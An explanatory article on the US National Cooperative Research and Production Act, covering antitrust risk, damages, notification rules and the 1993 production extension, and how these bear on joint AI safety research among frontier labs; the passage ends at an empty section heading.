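# The National Cooperative Research and Production Act and Joint AI Safety Research

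## Why joint research by competitors carries antitrust risk

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (15 U.S.C. 4301 to 4306) is a US federal law that lowers the antitrust risk for competing companies that do research, production or standards work together. Congress passed it in 1984 to cover only research, then extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. The Act exempts no one from antitrust law, so a joint venture can qualify under the Act, notify the government, and still violate antitrust law. Its members would then owe less in damages to the people they harmed than other violators would.

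The Act has drawn new interest because some frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, want to do safety work together. These labs are also one another's closest rivals. How much the Act helps them depends on how ordinary antitrust law would treat their joint work without it.

### Agreements in restraint of trade

The central provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 (15 U.S.C. 1), which outlaws every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade among the states or with foreign nations. A violation is a felony. A company faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison.

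Taken literally, the ban would cover much ordinary business. A guide from the Federal Trade Commission, which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, gives the example of two people who form a partnership. They restrain trade in a sense, since they no longer compete with each other, but the partnership may be lawful. Since 1911 the Supreme Court has read section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints.

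A plaintiff therefore has to prove that there was an agreement and that it was unreasonable. Section 1 does not cover what a company decides alone, though a separate provision on monopolies (15 U.S.C. 2) sometimes does. The agreement does not have to be a signed document. A Justice Department manual, quoted in Nicholas Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), refers to an "agreement, understanding or meeting of the minds" between at least two competitors. In a criminal case, that understanding is itself the offense, so prosecutors do not have to show that anyone acted on it.

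Imitating a competitor is different from agreeing with it. A small firm that follows larger firms' prices may give a court some reason to infer an agreement, but the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that it had never treated parallel behavior as conclusive proof of one. Two AI labs would have an agreement if their chief executives settled the delay of a model over the phone, but not merely because one lab delayed a model after reading that the other had.

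### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once there is an agreement, the court has to decide how closely to examine it. The U.S. Supreme Court restated the two main methods in *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018). A few kinds of restraint fall under the per se rule because they "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". These are nearly always agreements between competitors. The FTC lists price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets. Felstead adds output restrictions, in which competitors agree to make, develop or release less than each would alone. Under this rule, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendants made the agreement, and the defendants cannot defend it by arguing that it did some good.

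In 1973, for example, a federal grand jury in Louisiana indicted several makers of ready-mix concrete for conspiring to fix prices, and every defendant pleaded no contest. In a price-fixing case like this, it does not matter whether the price was fair.

Everything else goes to the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. It has three steps:

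1. The plaintiff must prove a substantial harm to competition in the relevant market.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show that the restraint also helps competition.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement could reasonably have achieved the same benefit.

American Express's contracts barred merchants from encouraging customers to use other cards. The federal government and several states sued in October 2010 and won after a seven-week trial, but an appeals court reversed the decision. The Supreme Court also ruled for American Express in June 2018, nearly eight years after the suit began, holding that the plaintiffs had failed at the first step of the rule of reason. They had shown that merchants paid higher fees, but the Court held that the market included cardholders as well as merchants, and the plaintiffs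 had not proved that the combined price of a card transaction was above the competitive level. The number of transactions had also grown by 30 percent in five years.

Those contracts were between a card network and its merchants, and courts are warier of agreements between rivals. In a case about competing dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers, the Court looked at the actual effects and found the agreement anticompetitive without precisely defining the market. Courts also use a shortened inquiry, the "quick look", for arrangements whose harm would be obvious to anyone with a basic understanding of economics. Avoiding the per se rule therefore helps a defendant a great deal, but the defendant can still lose.

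Joint research normally falls under the rule of reason, and the FTC accepts that dealings through joint ventures and standards groups are often harmless or good for competition. But joint research can weaken competition. Two companies that would each have looked for a better chip design may instead run one project, at whatever speed suits them both. Their engineers may learn each other's budgets and launch dates at weekly meetings. Their agreement may also restrict who can sell the result and where. Calling the deal a joint venture does not make such a restriction lawful. When the agencies were drafting guidelines on collaboration among competitors, an FTC speaker denied that "anything goes" once a deal carries that label.

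A clause that limits what members may develop or release carries the most antitrust risk, because it looks like an output restriction. The per se rule has exceptions even for such clauses. Felstead points to Supreme Court language that exempts some arrangements with which judges have little experience, and some industries that could not offer their product without restraints among competitors. Sports leagues are the standard example of such an industry, because teams have to agree on the size of the field before they can sell tickets to a game.

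### Who can sue

Four kinds of plaintiff can bring a federal antitrust case against a research venture. The damages provisions come from the *Clayton Act* of 1914.

| Plaintiff | Main provisions | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | 15 U.S.C. 1, 4 and 15a | Criminal fines and prison terms; injunctions; treble damages where the United States itself suffered the loss |
| Federal Trade Commission | 15 U.S.C. 45 | Orders to stop the conduct; it has no criminal powers |
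| State attorneys general | 15 U.S.C. 15c | Treble damages on behalf of the state's residents, plus costs and legal fees; they can also sue under state antitrust law |
| Private plaintiffs | 15 U.S.C. 15 and 26 | Treble damages, costs and legal fees; injunctions |

Private plaintiffs matter most for a company weighing a joint project because they bring most of the cases. If the United States wins a criminal or civil antitrust judgment, a private plaintiff can use it as initial proof of the violation, which the defendant must then rebut (15 U.S.C. 16(a)). This does not apply to a settlement that the court enters before any witness has testified, which is one reason to settle early. Private plaintiffs normally have four years to sue (15 U.S.C. 15b), but that period is suspended during a government case and for a year afterwards. In New Orleans, a construction company that had bought concrete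 sued one of the suppliers in 1975, two years after the indictments.

Regulators can therefore offer companies only limited protection. In 2014 the two agencies published a statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without raising antitrust concerns. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommends something similar for AI safety, but acknowledges that the 2014 statement was neither enforceable nor binding. A company that relies on such a statement can be fairly confident that the agencies won't act against it, but its customers can still sue.

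### What a losing defendant pays

Under 15 U.S.C. 15, a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit recovers three times the proven loss, known as treble damages. The proven loss alone is called actual damages. The Clayton Act makes an exception for foreign governments, which recover only actual damages unless they meet conditions that include acting mainly as commercial buyers or sellers.

Antitrust defendants are also jointly and severally liable, so a plaintiff may collect the whole award from any one of them. Suppose three companies run a joint laboratory, and a court finds that they used it to hold back a product, which cost buyers $100 million. The trebled judgment is $300 million, and the buyers can collect all of it from the richest company.

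That member cannot make the other two pay a share. The concrete supplier in New Orleans asked the courts for a right of contribution, which would let one wrongdoer recover part of the damages from the others, and in 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused. Supporters of contribution had argued that it was fairer, and that a defendant facing all the damages would have more reason to give evidence against the rest. Opponents answered that the risk of having to pay everything was itself a strong deterrent, because few firms would want to take it. The Court did not choose between these arguments. It found nothing about contribution in the Sherman Act or the Clayton Act and left the matter to Congress.

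The rules on legal fees also favor plaintiffs. In most American litigation, each side pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. In an antitrust damages suit, a plaintiff who wins recovers a reasonable attorney's fee on top of damages, but a defendant who wins ordinarily recovers no fees. In a suit by a state attorney general, however, the court may award fees to a winning defendant if the state sued in bad faith or to harass (15 U.S.C. 15c(d)(2)).

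Together, these rules can stop a project that is probably lawful. Suppose counsel for one member of the joint laboratory puts the chance of losing a suit at 2 percent. If the members owed only actual damages and split them evenly, that member's expected cost would be about $670,000. If it fears having to pay the whole trebled award alone, the figure is $6 million, nine times as much, before any fees. A project worth $4 million to the company would justify the risk only in the first case, even though the law on what conduct is legal is the same in both.

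In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.*, a 1978 price-fixing case, the Supreme Court warned of "overdeterrence," meaning that businesspeople who cannot tell exactly what the law prohibits may avoid useful conduct close to the legal limit. The warning was about criminal penalties, but the Court raised the same concern in 1981 when it discussed treble damages and contribution.

### The case for a new law in 1984

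Congress took up the argument when legislators were worried about foreign competition, mostly from Japan, whose government had organized joint chip research among its leading electronics firms in the late 1970s. The Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative R&D* (2012) describes the reasoning behind the 1984 law. The reasoning was that such research is slow, risky, and often too expensive for one company. Companies that pool it share the cost and avoid duplicating work. If fear of antitrust law kept them from pooling it, American industry would needlessly fall behind.

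Two parts of that reasoning were open to challenge. Opponents of joint ventures said that cooperation weakens the competition that produces new ideas. Policy at the time also relied on a "pipeline" model of innovation, in which more research leads to more products. The Congressional Research Service reports that this model has since lost support, because most innovations are small improvements to existing products and many involve no research stage.

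The evidence that antitrust had deterred joint research was thin. In its account of the 1984 law, the Congressional Research Service cites no project that a company had abandoned on legal advice, and no estimate of how many there might have been. Some of the history it recounts suggests that companies could set up large research consortia under the old rules. The electric utilities had run a shared research institute since 1973. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, which did research for its member firms, and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which paid for research at universities, both started in the early 1980s, before the law existed. Years later, the FTC speaker on the draft guidelines said that true joint ventures "are rarely challenged under the antitrust laws".

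None of this refutes the claim. When lawyers talk a company out of a venture, they leave no public record, and even a small chance of a lawsuit matters when the possible judgment is so large. The two agencies acknowledged in their 2000 guidelines that a perception of hostility in antitrust law "may deter" useful collaborations, but nobody seems to have measured how often it did.

### The same question from frontier labs

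Frontier labs now make the same claim about safety work, and again it rests more on argument than on measurement. In a 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, Anthropic asked regulators to spell out what safety coordination the antitrust laws permit. Felstead, who quotes the request, thinks the possibility of a suit can deter labs even if their fears are misplaced. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines without replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked that any new version deal specifically with AI safety. Some antitrust lawyers think the labs are too timid. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the talk of an antitrust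 waiver suggests. But on September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The plaintiffs object only to companies agreeing to slow down together, not to a company deciding to do so on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026).

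## The 1984 Act: notification, rule of reason, limited damages and fees

The Act deals mainly with what happens once someone sues a joint venture. Section 4302 requires a court to weigh the venture's effects on competition before finding it illegal. Under section 4304, a plaintiff who brings a baseless case may have to pay the venture's legal fees. Both rules cover every joint venture that fits the definition in section 4301, even if its members never notified the government. Only section 4303, which replaces treble damages with actual damages, requires a notification. The Department of Justice's instructions page, *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, makes the same distinction and calls the rule of reason and the fee provisions "automatic".

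The FTC's short summary of the Act mentions protections only for ventures with a "voluntary, prior written notification", which could wrongly suggest that the Act gives unnotified ventures no protection. The word "prior" is also misleading, because a venture may file up to 90 days after its members sign their agreement.

An arrangement can qualify under the Act and still break the law. The definition in section 4301 lists the purposes that count, such as experiments and testing, and then excludes eight kinds of conduct. Ordinary antitrust law applies to an agreement outside the definition, and a court may well find that agreement lawful.

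### The rule of reason, with or without a filing

Under 15 U.S.C. § 4302, a court may not treat a person's conduct in "making or performing a contract to carry out a joint venture" as illegal per se. The rule applies in any case under the federal antitrust laws or a similar state law, whether the Justice Department, the FTC, a state attorney general or a private plaintiff brings it.

The rule-of-reason provision changes little for most joint research, since courts would have applied that test anyway. Congress more or less accepted this in 1993, when it found only that the antitrust laws "may have been mistakenly perceived to inhibit" useful cooperation and described its purpose as clarifying which test applies.

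The certainty matters more when the only two companies able to do some kind of research decide to do it together. A plaintiff could describe this as two rivals agreeing to stop competing, and ask the court to apply the per se rule or at least a quick look. Section 4302 rules out the per se rule for anything inside the definition. It also requires the court to consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", which makes a quick look hard to justify, so the plaintiff would have to prove the harm.

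But section 4302 also gives that plaintiff an argument, because it requires the court to consider effects in "research, development, product, process, and service markets". The 1984 text mentioned only research and development, and Congress added the rest in 1993. A research market consists of the companies that could do a given kind of research, even if none of them sells anything yet. If five companies could develop a test for deception in AI models and two of them pool their work, four separate efforts remain. If only those two could have developed it, one effort remains, and a plaintiff can argue that competition has suffered although no product exists and nobody has paid a higher price.

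The 1993 amendments also added a sentence on foreign competition, which requires a court defining the market to consider "worldwide capacity" to the extent appropriate in the circumstances. Two American companies might hold 60 percent of the country's capacity for some line of research but only 15 percent of the world's. The companies could then argue that the smaller figure is the right one, but a court could reasonably ignore foreign laboratories whose work never reaches American customers.

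### Fees for a baseless suit

Section 4304 keeps a winning plaintiff's usual right to legal fees and gives a winning defendant a limited one. If the defendant substantially prevails, the court must award it costs and a reasonable attorney's fee, but only if the claim, or the plaintiff's conduct in litigating it, was "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith". A plaintiff with a respectable claim could therefore owe fees for pursuing it in bad faith. The rule applies to suits for both injunctions and damages.

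A venture that defeats a serious claim after several years of litigation therefore still pays its own lawyers. The provision probably discourages some nuisance suits, but it does not reduce the cost of defending a close case, the kind that counsel for a joint project would worry about.

Section 4304(b) lets the court reduce a winning party's fee award for misconduct during the litigation. For example, if a winning plaintiff is due $5 million in fees but filed a frivolous motion that cost the defendants $1 million to answer, the court may award $4 million instead. The same rule applies to a winning defendant.

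### Actual damages for notified ventures

Section 4303(a) limits damages only if the claim results from conduct within the scope of a notification and the plaintiff sued after that notification took effect. The text does not require the conduct itself to come after the notification, so a venture that files a notification in its third month seems to get the lower limit for its earlier work too. A plaintiff who sues before the notification takes effect keeps the right to treble damages.

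The limit also covers suits by state attorneys general on behalf of residents (4303(b)) and claims under state antitrust laws (4303(c)). Without 4303(c), a plaintiff could have avoided the limit by suing under any state statute that allowed more than actual damages.

In return for the limit on damages, plaintiffs get more interest. Under the ordinary rule in 15 U.S.C. 15, a court may add simple interest on actual damages, but only from the day the plaintiff serves the complaint. Under 4303(d), the court must award interest from the earliest date for which the plaintiff can establish injury, unless it finds that unjust. The earlier start date can matter because a lawsuit may begin years after the injury.

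28 U.S.C. 1961, the federal statute on interest after judgment, sets the rate at the average yield on one-year Treasury securities in the week before the judgment. For judgments entered from August 10 to 16, 2026, the rate was 4.04 percent, according to *Post-Judgment Interest Rates* from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas.

Suppose a court finds that a joint laboratory unreasonably ended competition between its members' research programs, and that this cost buyers $200 million five years before the judgment. Under the ordinary rule the buyers recover three times the loss, or $600 million. If the members had notified the venture and the conduct fell within the notification, the buyers recover the loss once, plus five years of interest. At 4 percent, compounded yearly, that comes to

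$200 million × 1.04⁵ ≈ $243 million

The members save about $357 million. The compounding is arguable, because section 4303 adopts "the rate" in 28 U.S.C. 1961 without mentioning the separate subsection that compounds it. But simple interest would make the total owed $240 million, which is little different over five years. Interest would take many years to cancel the benefit of notifying, since a debt needs about 28 years to triple at 4 percent and more than eleven at 10 percent.

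Section 4303 reduces the judgment but does not divide it among the members, so one member may still have to pay all of it, with no right of contribution from the others. In the earlier example of a $100 million loss, one member's expected cost was $6 million. If the conduct qualifies and the members have filed notification, that falls to $2 million, or about $2.4 million with five years of interest, which is low enough for the $4 million project to go ahead.

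### How a venture notifies

Under section 4305(a), any member can file on the venture's behalf. It must send the notification to the Justice Department and the FTC at the same time, no later than 90 days after the members enter into a written agreement to form the venture. The U.S. Code does not provide for a late original filing. A joint venture can exist under the Act without a written agreement, but the deadline is counted from the date of one, so companies that already cooperate informally would be wise to sign a written agreement before they file.

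A research venture must disclose its members and purpose. A production venture must also provide details about nationality and control. The Justice Department asks for a letter with this information, a draft of the public notice with specific margins, and the name of someone who can approve the final version. The members can send all of it by email.

Deciding how much to disclose is harder. When Congress extended the Act in 1993, Anne Bingaman, then head of the Antitrust Division, wrote in a statement included in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Implements New Notice Provisions of the National Cooperative Production Amendments* (1993) that members should name "the real parties in interest" and could otherwise use their own discretion in describing the venture. She warned, however, that their protection would depend on an adequate notification. A fuller description gives the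 agencies more to investigate, but a thin one may leave some of the venture's later work outside the limit on damages.

Members risk less by describing their venture fully because most of the filing stays confidential. The public sees only a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, that names the members and describes the planned work "in general terms". Section 4305(d) exempts the rest of the filing from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, along with anything the agencies learn when they investigate the venture for antitrust violations. This material can still be disclosed in a court or administrative case, under a protective order.

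The public learns little from notices published under the Act. For example, the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act Of 1993* (2024) covers the Defense Industrial Based Consortium, a research group of weapons makers, universities and their suppliers. It names well over a hundred members, including Boeing and Raytheon, but describes the group's plans in a single paragraph. The consortium will do research, development and prototyping to strengthen the defense industry, in twelve areas that range from hypersonics to "workforce development". A competitor could not learn much about any particular project from that description.

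### When the protection starts

The government must publish a notice within 30 days of receiving a notification (4305(b)). In practice the Justice Department handles all the notices, and it sometimes misses the deadline. The consortium's dates come from its original notice and two later Department of Justice notices, one from September 2024 and the other titled *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2025). For comparison, a Department of Justice notice (2024) gives the dates for the Bytecode Alliance Foundation, another venture that has filed under the Act.

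| Notification | Filed | Published | Days | Protection dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytecode Alliance, original | April 20, 2022 | May 13, 2022 | 23 | May 13, 2022 |
| Defense consortium, original | February 21, 2024 | June 24, 2024 | 124 | About March 22, 2024 |
| Defense consortium, update | June 28, 2024 | September 16, 2024 | 80 | About July 28, 2024 |
| Defense consortium, update | October 18, 2024 | January 24, 2025 | 98 | About November 17, 2024 |

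The last column follows from 4305(c). If the notice appears on time, protection starts on the day of publication. If it is late, protection starts when the 30 days run out, so the government's delay does not hurt the members, but they get no protection until the notice appears. The defense consortium formed on December 31, 2023, and filed on day 52 of the 90 it was allowed. If a buyer had sued on May 1, 2024, the consortium could not yet have claimed the limit on damages, because the Department had not published the notice. Once the notice appeared on June 24, protection would have applied retroactively from March, before the suit. Under the Act's wording, the buyer's claim would then have been reduced from treble to actual damages partway through the case.

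The venture can withdraw its notification before the notice is published (4305(e)), in which case the Department publishes nothing and the members get no protection. Members also have a right to see the notice before publication. According to *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, a section of the Department of Justice's manual for antitrust staff, the Department asks for objections within two working days. The manual has been under revision since at least May 2025, so some of these details may change.

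The staff can also reject an inadequate filing and decline to publish until the venture sends a proper one. The venture could not challenge that decision in court, because section 4305(f) bars judicial review of anything the agencies do, or fail to do, with a notification.

### Keeping it up to date

When a member joins or leaves, the venture must report the change to both agencies within 90 days "in order to maintain the protections" of section 4303. A consortium that lets companies join at any time may therefore have to file every quarter. If it misses a filing, it is unclear whether only the new member goes without the limit on damages or the whole venture loses it, and a careful lawyer would assume the latter.

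Ventures must also file again when they take up work that their earlier filing did not describe. Suppose three AI labs file a notification for a project to test models for dangerous biological knowledge, and a year later the same staff start testing for cyberattack skills. The new work may well qualify as a joint venture, in which case the rule of reason (section 4302) and the provision on attorney's fees (section 4304) would apply to it at once. The limit on damages would apply only if the original description was broad enough or the labs filed again.

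These updates deserve careful proofreading. In October 2024, the defense consortium filed a report of membership changes. The notice printed the following January lists hundreds of companies and universities, including Boeing, Raytheon and many other founding members, that "have withdrawn as parties to this venture". If the notice is accurate, much of the consortium left within about a year of its founding. It seems more likely that someone described the list wrongly, and if so, the public record now misstates the membership on which the protection depends.

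### What a notified venture can still lose

Section 4303 replaces the damages available to private plaintiffs under 15 U.S.C. 15 and to state attorneys general under 15 U.S.C. 15c, and it caps damages under similar state laws. Ventures remain subject to all other antitrust remedies and penalties.

- A private plaintiff or the government can still ask a court for an injunction. For a research venture this may be worse than damages, since the order could end the project.
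- The Justice Department and the FTC can still bring their own cases. The Department normally reserves criminal charges for agreements of the per se kind, so it is unlikely to prosecute conduct that truly fits the definition. If it did, 4303 would not reduce the fine.
- Anyone the venture has unlawfully harmed can still recover the whole loss with interest and legal fees. In the example, that was $243 million before fees.
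- Conduct that the notification does not cover, or that 4301(b) excludes, can still lead to treble damages, even if the same companies do it at the same meetings.
- Foreign competition authorities can apply their own law. The U.S. Code defines "antitrust laws" in 4301 by reference to US statutes alone, and the Act adds only similar state laws. A venture that included Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would still have to comply with British law.

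Under 4303(f), a venture also loses the limit on damages for conduct that violates a decree or order from an earlier antitrust case challenging the same conduct as part of a joint venture. If the FTC orders three labs to stop exchanging launch dates through their joint project and they continue, a customer who sues over the exchange can claim treble damages, even if the labs' notification covered it. The order must date from after October 11, 1984, when the Act became law, and can come from a state or federal case.

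Section 4303 has another gap, which Congress may not have intended. When the federal government itself loses money through an antitrust violation, it sues under 15 U.S.C. 15a, which 4303 does not mention. In 1984 this made no difference, because the government could recover only actual damages. Congress raised the government's recovery to "threefold the damages" in 1990, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, then amended 4303 in 1993 and 2004 without adding 15a to it. On the plain text, the government can collect treble damages from a notified venture even though a private buyer cannot. The venture could point to the 1993 purpose clause, which refers to a "single-damages limitation" on civil liability and makes no exception for the government, but a court would probably give more weight to the operative wording.

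For a venture that sells to federal agencies, the difference could be large. If those agencies suffered $50 million of the $200 million loss, they would recover $150 million. The other buyers would recover their $150 million loss plus interest, about $182 million. The total would be roughly $332 million, almost $90 million more than if 4303 had covered everyone.

### Why filing is not approval

The Act has no approval step, so a notice in the Federal Register does not mean that the government has approved the venture. According to the Justice Department's manual, staff read each notification to prepare the notice and to see whether the filing "discloses information of antitrust concern" that would justify a preliminary inquiry. They publish the notice whether or not they open an inquiry, so a venture could appear in the Federal Register while the Department was investigating it.

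Congress expected some notified ventures to end up in court. A note to the 1993 amendments, which the U.S. Code (2011) reprints under section 4305, calls for reports listing any antitrust cases that the Justice Department or the FTC brought against notified ventures.

Section 4305(g) bars a venture from offering the agencies' handling of its notification, including their silence, as evidence that the venture was lawful. The venture may show a court that it disclosed the conduct and that the notice was published, but only to establish that the limit on damages applies.

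## The 1993 extension to joint production and its conditions on foreign firms

Under the 1984 Act, two companies could design a chip together and build prototypes, but the Act stopped protecting them once they opened a joint factory to make the chip for sale. Congress extended the Act to joint production in June 1993, with conditions that don't apply to joint research. A production venture gets the limit on damages only if its main factory is in the United States and its foreign members come from countries that treat American companies no worse than their own.

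### Why Congress added production

The case for the change was more commercial than scientific. Congress found in the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* that American living standards depended on technological innovation "and its profitable commercialization". Clinton (1993) said in *Remarks on Signing the National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* that the country led the world in basic research but had to be just as good at turning new technologies into products to sell. He expected new products to cost more than any one company could afford to develop and manufacture. Companies that shared a factory could split the cost and reach buyers sooner. The Heritage Foundation argued in *Increasing American Competitiveness Through Strategic Alliances* that companies stayed out of production alliances because antitrust law was so vague that they often could not tell in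 advance what was legal.

The extension took three Congresses to pass. Some early proposals went much further than the final law, including one that would have exempted government-certified ventures from all antitrust penalties and damages. The House passed a simple extension of the 1984 Act in 1990, but no bill reached the Senate floor. In the next Congress, the Senate passed a version, but the House adjourned without acting on it. The 1993 bill then went from introduction to signature in three months.

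The main critic, Stockdale (1993), wrote in *Antitrust and International Competitiveness* about the bills of 1991 and 1992, before the final text existed. Stockdale, who taught business at the University of Maryland, accepted the 1984 law but thought its reasoning did not apply to factories. Research produces information that competitors can copy, so a company that pays for research captures only part of the benefit and tends to do too little of it. A joint venture helps because the members agree to share the cost before competitors can copy the results. Factories do not have this problem because buyers pay for the goods they receive. Joint production is also more dangerous to competition, because companies that run a factory together have to decide how much it will make.

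Stockdale also doubted that antitrust law was stopping companies from producing jointly. Between 1984 and 1990 the Justice Department challenged three production ventures and the FTC four, and all seven involved joint marketing and severe market concentration. One would have combined two of the last three makers of automatic tampers, which maintain railway track, into a firm with 70 percent of the market. Seven government challenges are weak evidence about private suits, which worry companies more, but private suits had also declined over the previous 15 years. The American Bar Association's antitrust section could not confirm that businesses widely misunderstood the law.

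Stockdale thought the fear had been more reasonable for research before 1984. The Justice Department had told some companies that it intended to challenge their proposed research ventures, and had kept others waiting for an answer. This is firmer evidence than the Congressional Research Service gives in its account of the 1984 law, but it does not show how many projects companies abandoned.

The economists Carl Shapiro and Robert Willig offered a different reason to limit damages. Multiplying damages makes sense when violations are hard to detect. If victims discover only one price-fixing scheme in three, treble damages make violators pay, on average, for the harm they do. A venture that notifies the government has given up secrecy, so actual damages may be enough. Stockdale replied that companies usually announce a joint factory anyway, and that the filing adds little to what their competitors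 already know. This weakens the case for rewarding the filing, but it hardly supports treble damages for a venture everyone knows about. The members could still fix prices secretly at the factory's meetings, but they would owe treble damages for that, because section 4303 limits damages only for conduct within the scope of the notification.

### What Congress added to the definition

The 1984 text defined a "joint research and development venture". In 1993, Congress removed "research and development" from the term and added two purposes to the list in section 4301(a)(6). Subparagraph (D) covers "the production of a product, process, or service", and (E) covers testing in connection with the venture's own production. Congress also extended the purpose of exchanging research information to include production information.

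The 1993 extension did not cover joint selling. Two carmakers can make an engine together and divide the engines between them, but section 4301(b)(2) excludes an agreement on how they will market the engine to anyone else.

Under a new exclusion, 4301(b)(7), a venture may not use "existing facilities" for its production unless the use "involves the production of a new product or technology". Without this rule, competitors could have handed their plants to a joint venture, gone on making the same goods, and claimed the Act's protection. The country would have gained no new capacity, and buyers would have lost a choice of supplier. Stockdale had warned that a whole industry could combine its plants this way, set total output together, and so indirectly agree on price.

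If two battery companies pool their existing plants to make the same batteries as before, the definition excludes that production. It covers the production if they refit the plants to make a new kind of battery. It also covers making the old battery in a new plant, because the exclusion applies only to existing facilities.

Congress did not define "new product or technology". Stockdale complained that the same phrase in the earlier Senate bill was loose enough to cover a sterling silver garlic press, which slightly changes an old product and contains no new technology. Given how much the 1993 law's findings emphasize innovation, a court could reasonably require more than a slight change, but the text does not oblige it to.

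Production that falls under this exclusion loses all the Act's protections, including the rule of reason in section 4302 and the provision on legal fees in section 4304, but it may still be lawful. In 1984 the FTC allowed General Motors and Toyota, then the world's largest and third-largest carmakers, to jointly produce an existing Toyota model, partly because General Motors would learn Toyota's production methods. A similar venture in an existing plant today would probably fall outside the Act unless the companies could point to some new technology, but the FTC's reasons for allowing it would be just as good.

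### The two conditions in section 4306

Congress put the conditions on location and nationality in a new section, 15 U.S.C. 4306. The limit on damages does not apply to a venture's production unless both are met:

1. The "principal facilities" for the production are in the United States or its territories.
2. Every member, and every person who controls a member, is either American or from a country whose law treats Americans no less favorably than its own people when they take part in joint production ventures.

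The first condition allows some foreign production, since only the principal facilities have to be in the United States. The Act has no test for which facilities are principal. A venture with a large plant in Ohio and a small one in Canada should meet the condition, but it is unclear whether a venture with equal-sized plants in the two countries would.

The second condition compares how a foreign country's antitrust law treats Americans with how it treats the country's own companies. The law need not be as generous as American law. A country that restricted all joint production would meet the condition as long as it restricted its own companies equally.

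Countries can also satisfy the condition by treaty. According to a House committee report, which the Department of Justice quoted when it put the amendments into effect in 1993, a country's "law" includes its international agreements with the United States. A treaty of friendship and commerce, an investment treaty or a free trade agreement is enough if it provides for equal treatment. According to the department's manual, this "includes most countries".

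The condition also applies to anyone who controls a member. Committee reports from both houses define control as the power to direct a company's management or policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or participation on the board. An American company with a foreign parent therefore has to consider the parent's country too. If any member or controller fails to qualify, the whole venture, including its American members, loses its limit on damages for production.

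### What the conditions leave alone

The conditions in section 4306 apply only to the limit on damages, and only for production ventures. A production venture that fails both conditions still gets the rule of reason and the provision on legal fees. A research venture does not have to meet the conditions, wherever its members come from and wherever it works. Making prototypes for experiments counts as research under section 4301(a)(6)(C), so a venture can also do that abroad without meeting the conditions.

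The table applies these rules to five ventures whose conduct otherwise fits the definition.

| Venture | Rule of reason and fee provision (4302, 4304) | Limit on damages after notification (4303) |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and Chinese companies do research in Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| Two American companies make a battery in a new plant in Ohio | Yes | Yes |
| The same two companies make it in a new plant in Mexico | Yes | No |
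| One of them makes it in Ohio with a partner whose country discriminates against Americans | Yes | No |
| Two American companies pool existing plants in Ohio to make an existing battery | No | No |

The Department of Justice's filing instructions are stricter than the statute. Under the instructions, a production venture that fails the conditions "is not eligible to file a notification", whereas section 4306 only withholds the limit on damages from its production. By the wording of section 4306, a venture that does research in California and makes the resulting product in Mexico should keep the limit for its research. But if the staff followed the instructions literally, they might refuse the filing, and the venture's members could not challenge the refusal in court. The members would be safer organizing the research as a separate venture with its own notification.

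A joint AI laboratory would have to meet the conditions only if training a model or releasing a testing tool counted as production, and the Act does not specify whether either does.

### Disclosing nationality

The government needs to know who the members are to check the second condition, so a venture with production among its purposes must disclose the identity and nationality of each member and of anyone who controls one, alone or as part of a group (4305(a)(1)(C)). For a corporation, the Department asks for its name, where it is incorporated and where it has its main offices. It also asks where the venture's main production facilities are. A venture that only does research does not have to disclose nationality or ownership.

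Little of this becomes public. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act*, a model for production ventures, states that the members disclosed their nationalities but lists only each member's name, city, and state or country. A Texas-based company controlled from abroad would appear only as a Texas company. The mention of nationality does make production ventures easier to find, because the Department's sample notice for other joint ventures omits it.

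### How much companies used the extension

To measure the 1993 law's results, Congress required the Attorney General to report every year for six years, listing each venture that had filed a notification, its purpose, and the nationality of anyone required to disclose it. Every three years, the Attorney General also had to describe the technologies that production ventures pursued most often and assess how competitive American industry was in them. A third set of reports, due after one, three and six years, had to examine how foreign countries treated American companies in production ventures. These reports had to cover every country whose companies had disclosed their nationality under the Act. The Senate's companion bill, the *National Cooperative Production Amendments Act of 1993*, would have continued the reporting for nine years.

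The last of these reports was due in the summer of 1999. A few months later, Dougherty (1999), a law professor at Cleveland State University, wrote in *Antitrust Advantages to Joint Ventures under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act* that it was "impossible to say" how many companies had taken advantage of the Act. Dougherty also searched for court decisions applying the Act and found none. The reports were meant to inform "Congress and the American people", but if the Department did submit them, they do not seem to have circulated widely.

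It is unclear what the reports found or how many ventures have declared production as a purpose. Total filings are not a count of production ventures, because they also include research ventures and, since 2004, standards bodies. Stockdale predicted that the extension would at best have little effect on the economy and at worst encourage collusion, while Clinton expected it to create new productive capacity. Both predictions are hard to test without a count of production ventures.

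### Were the conditions protectionist?

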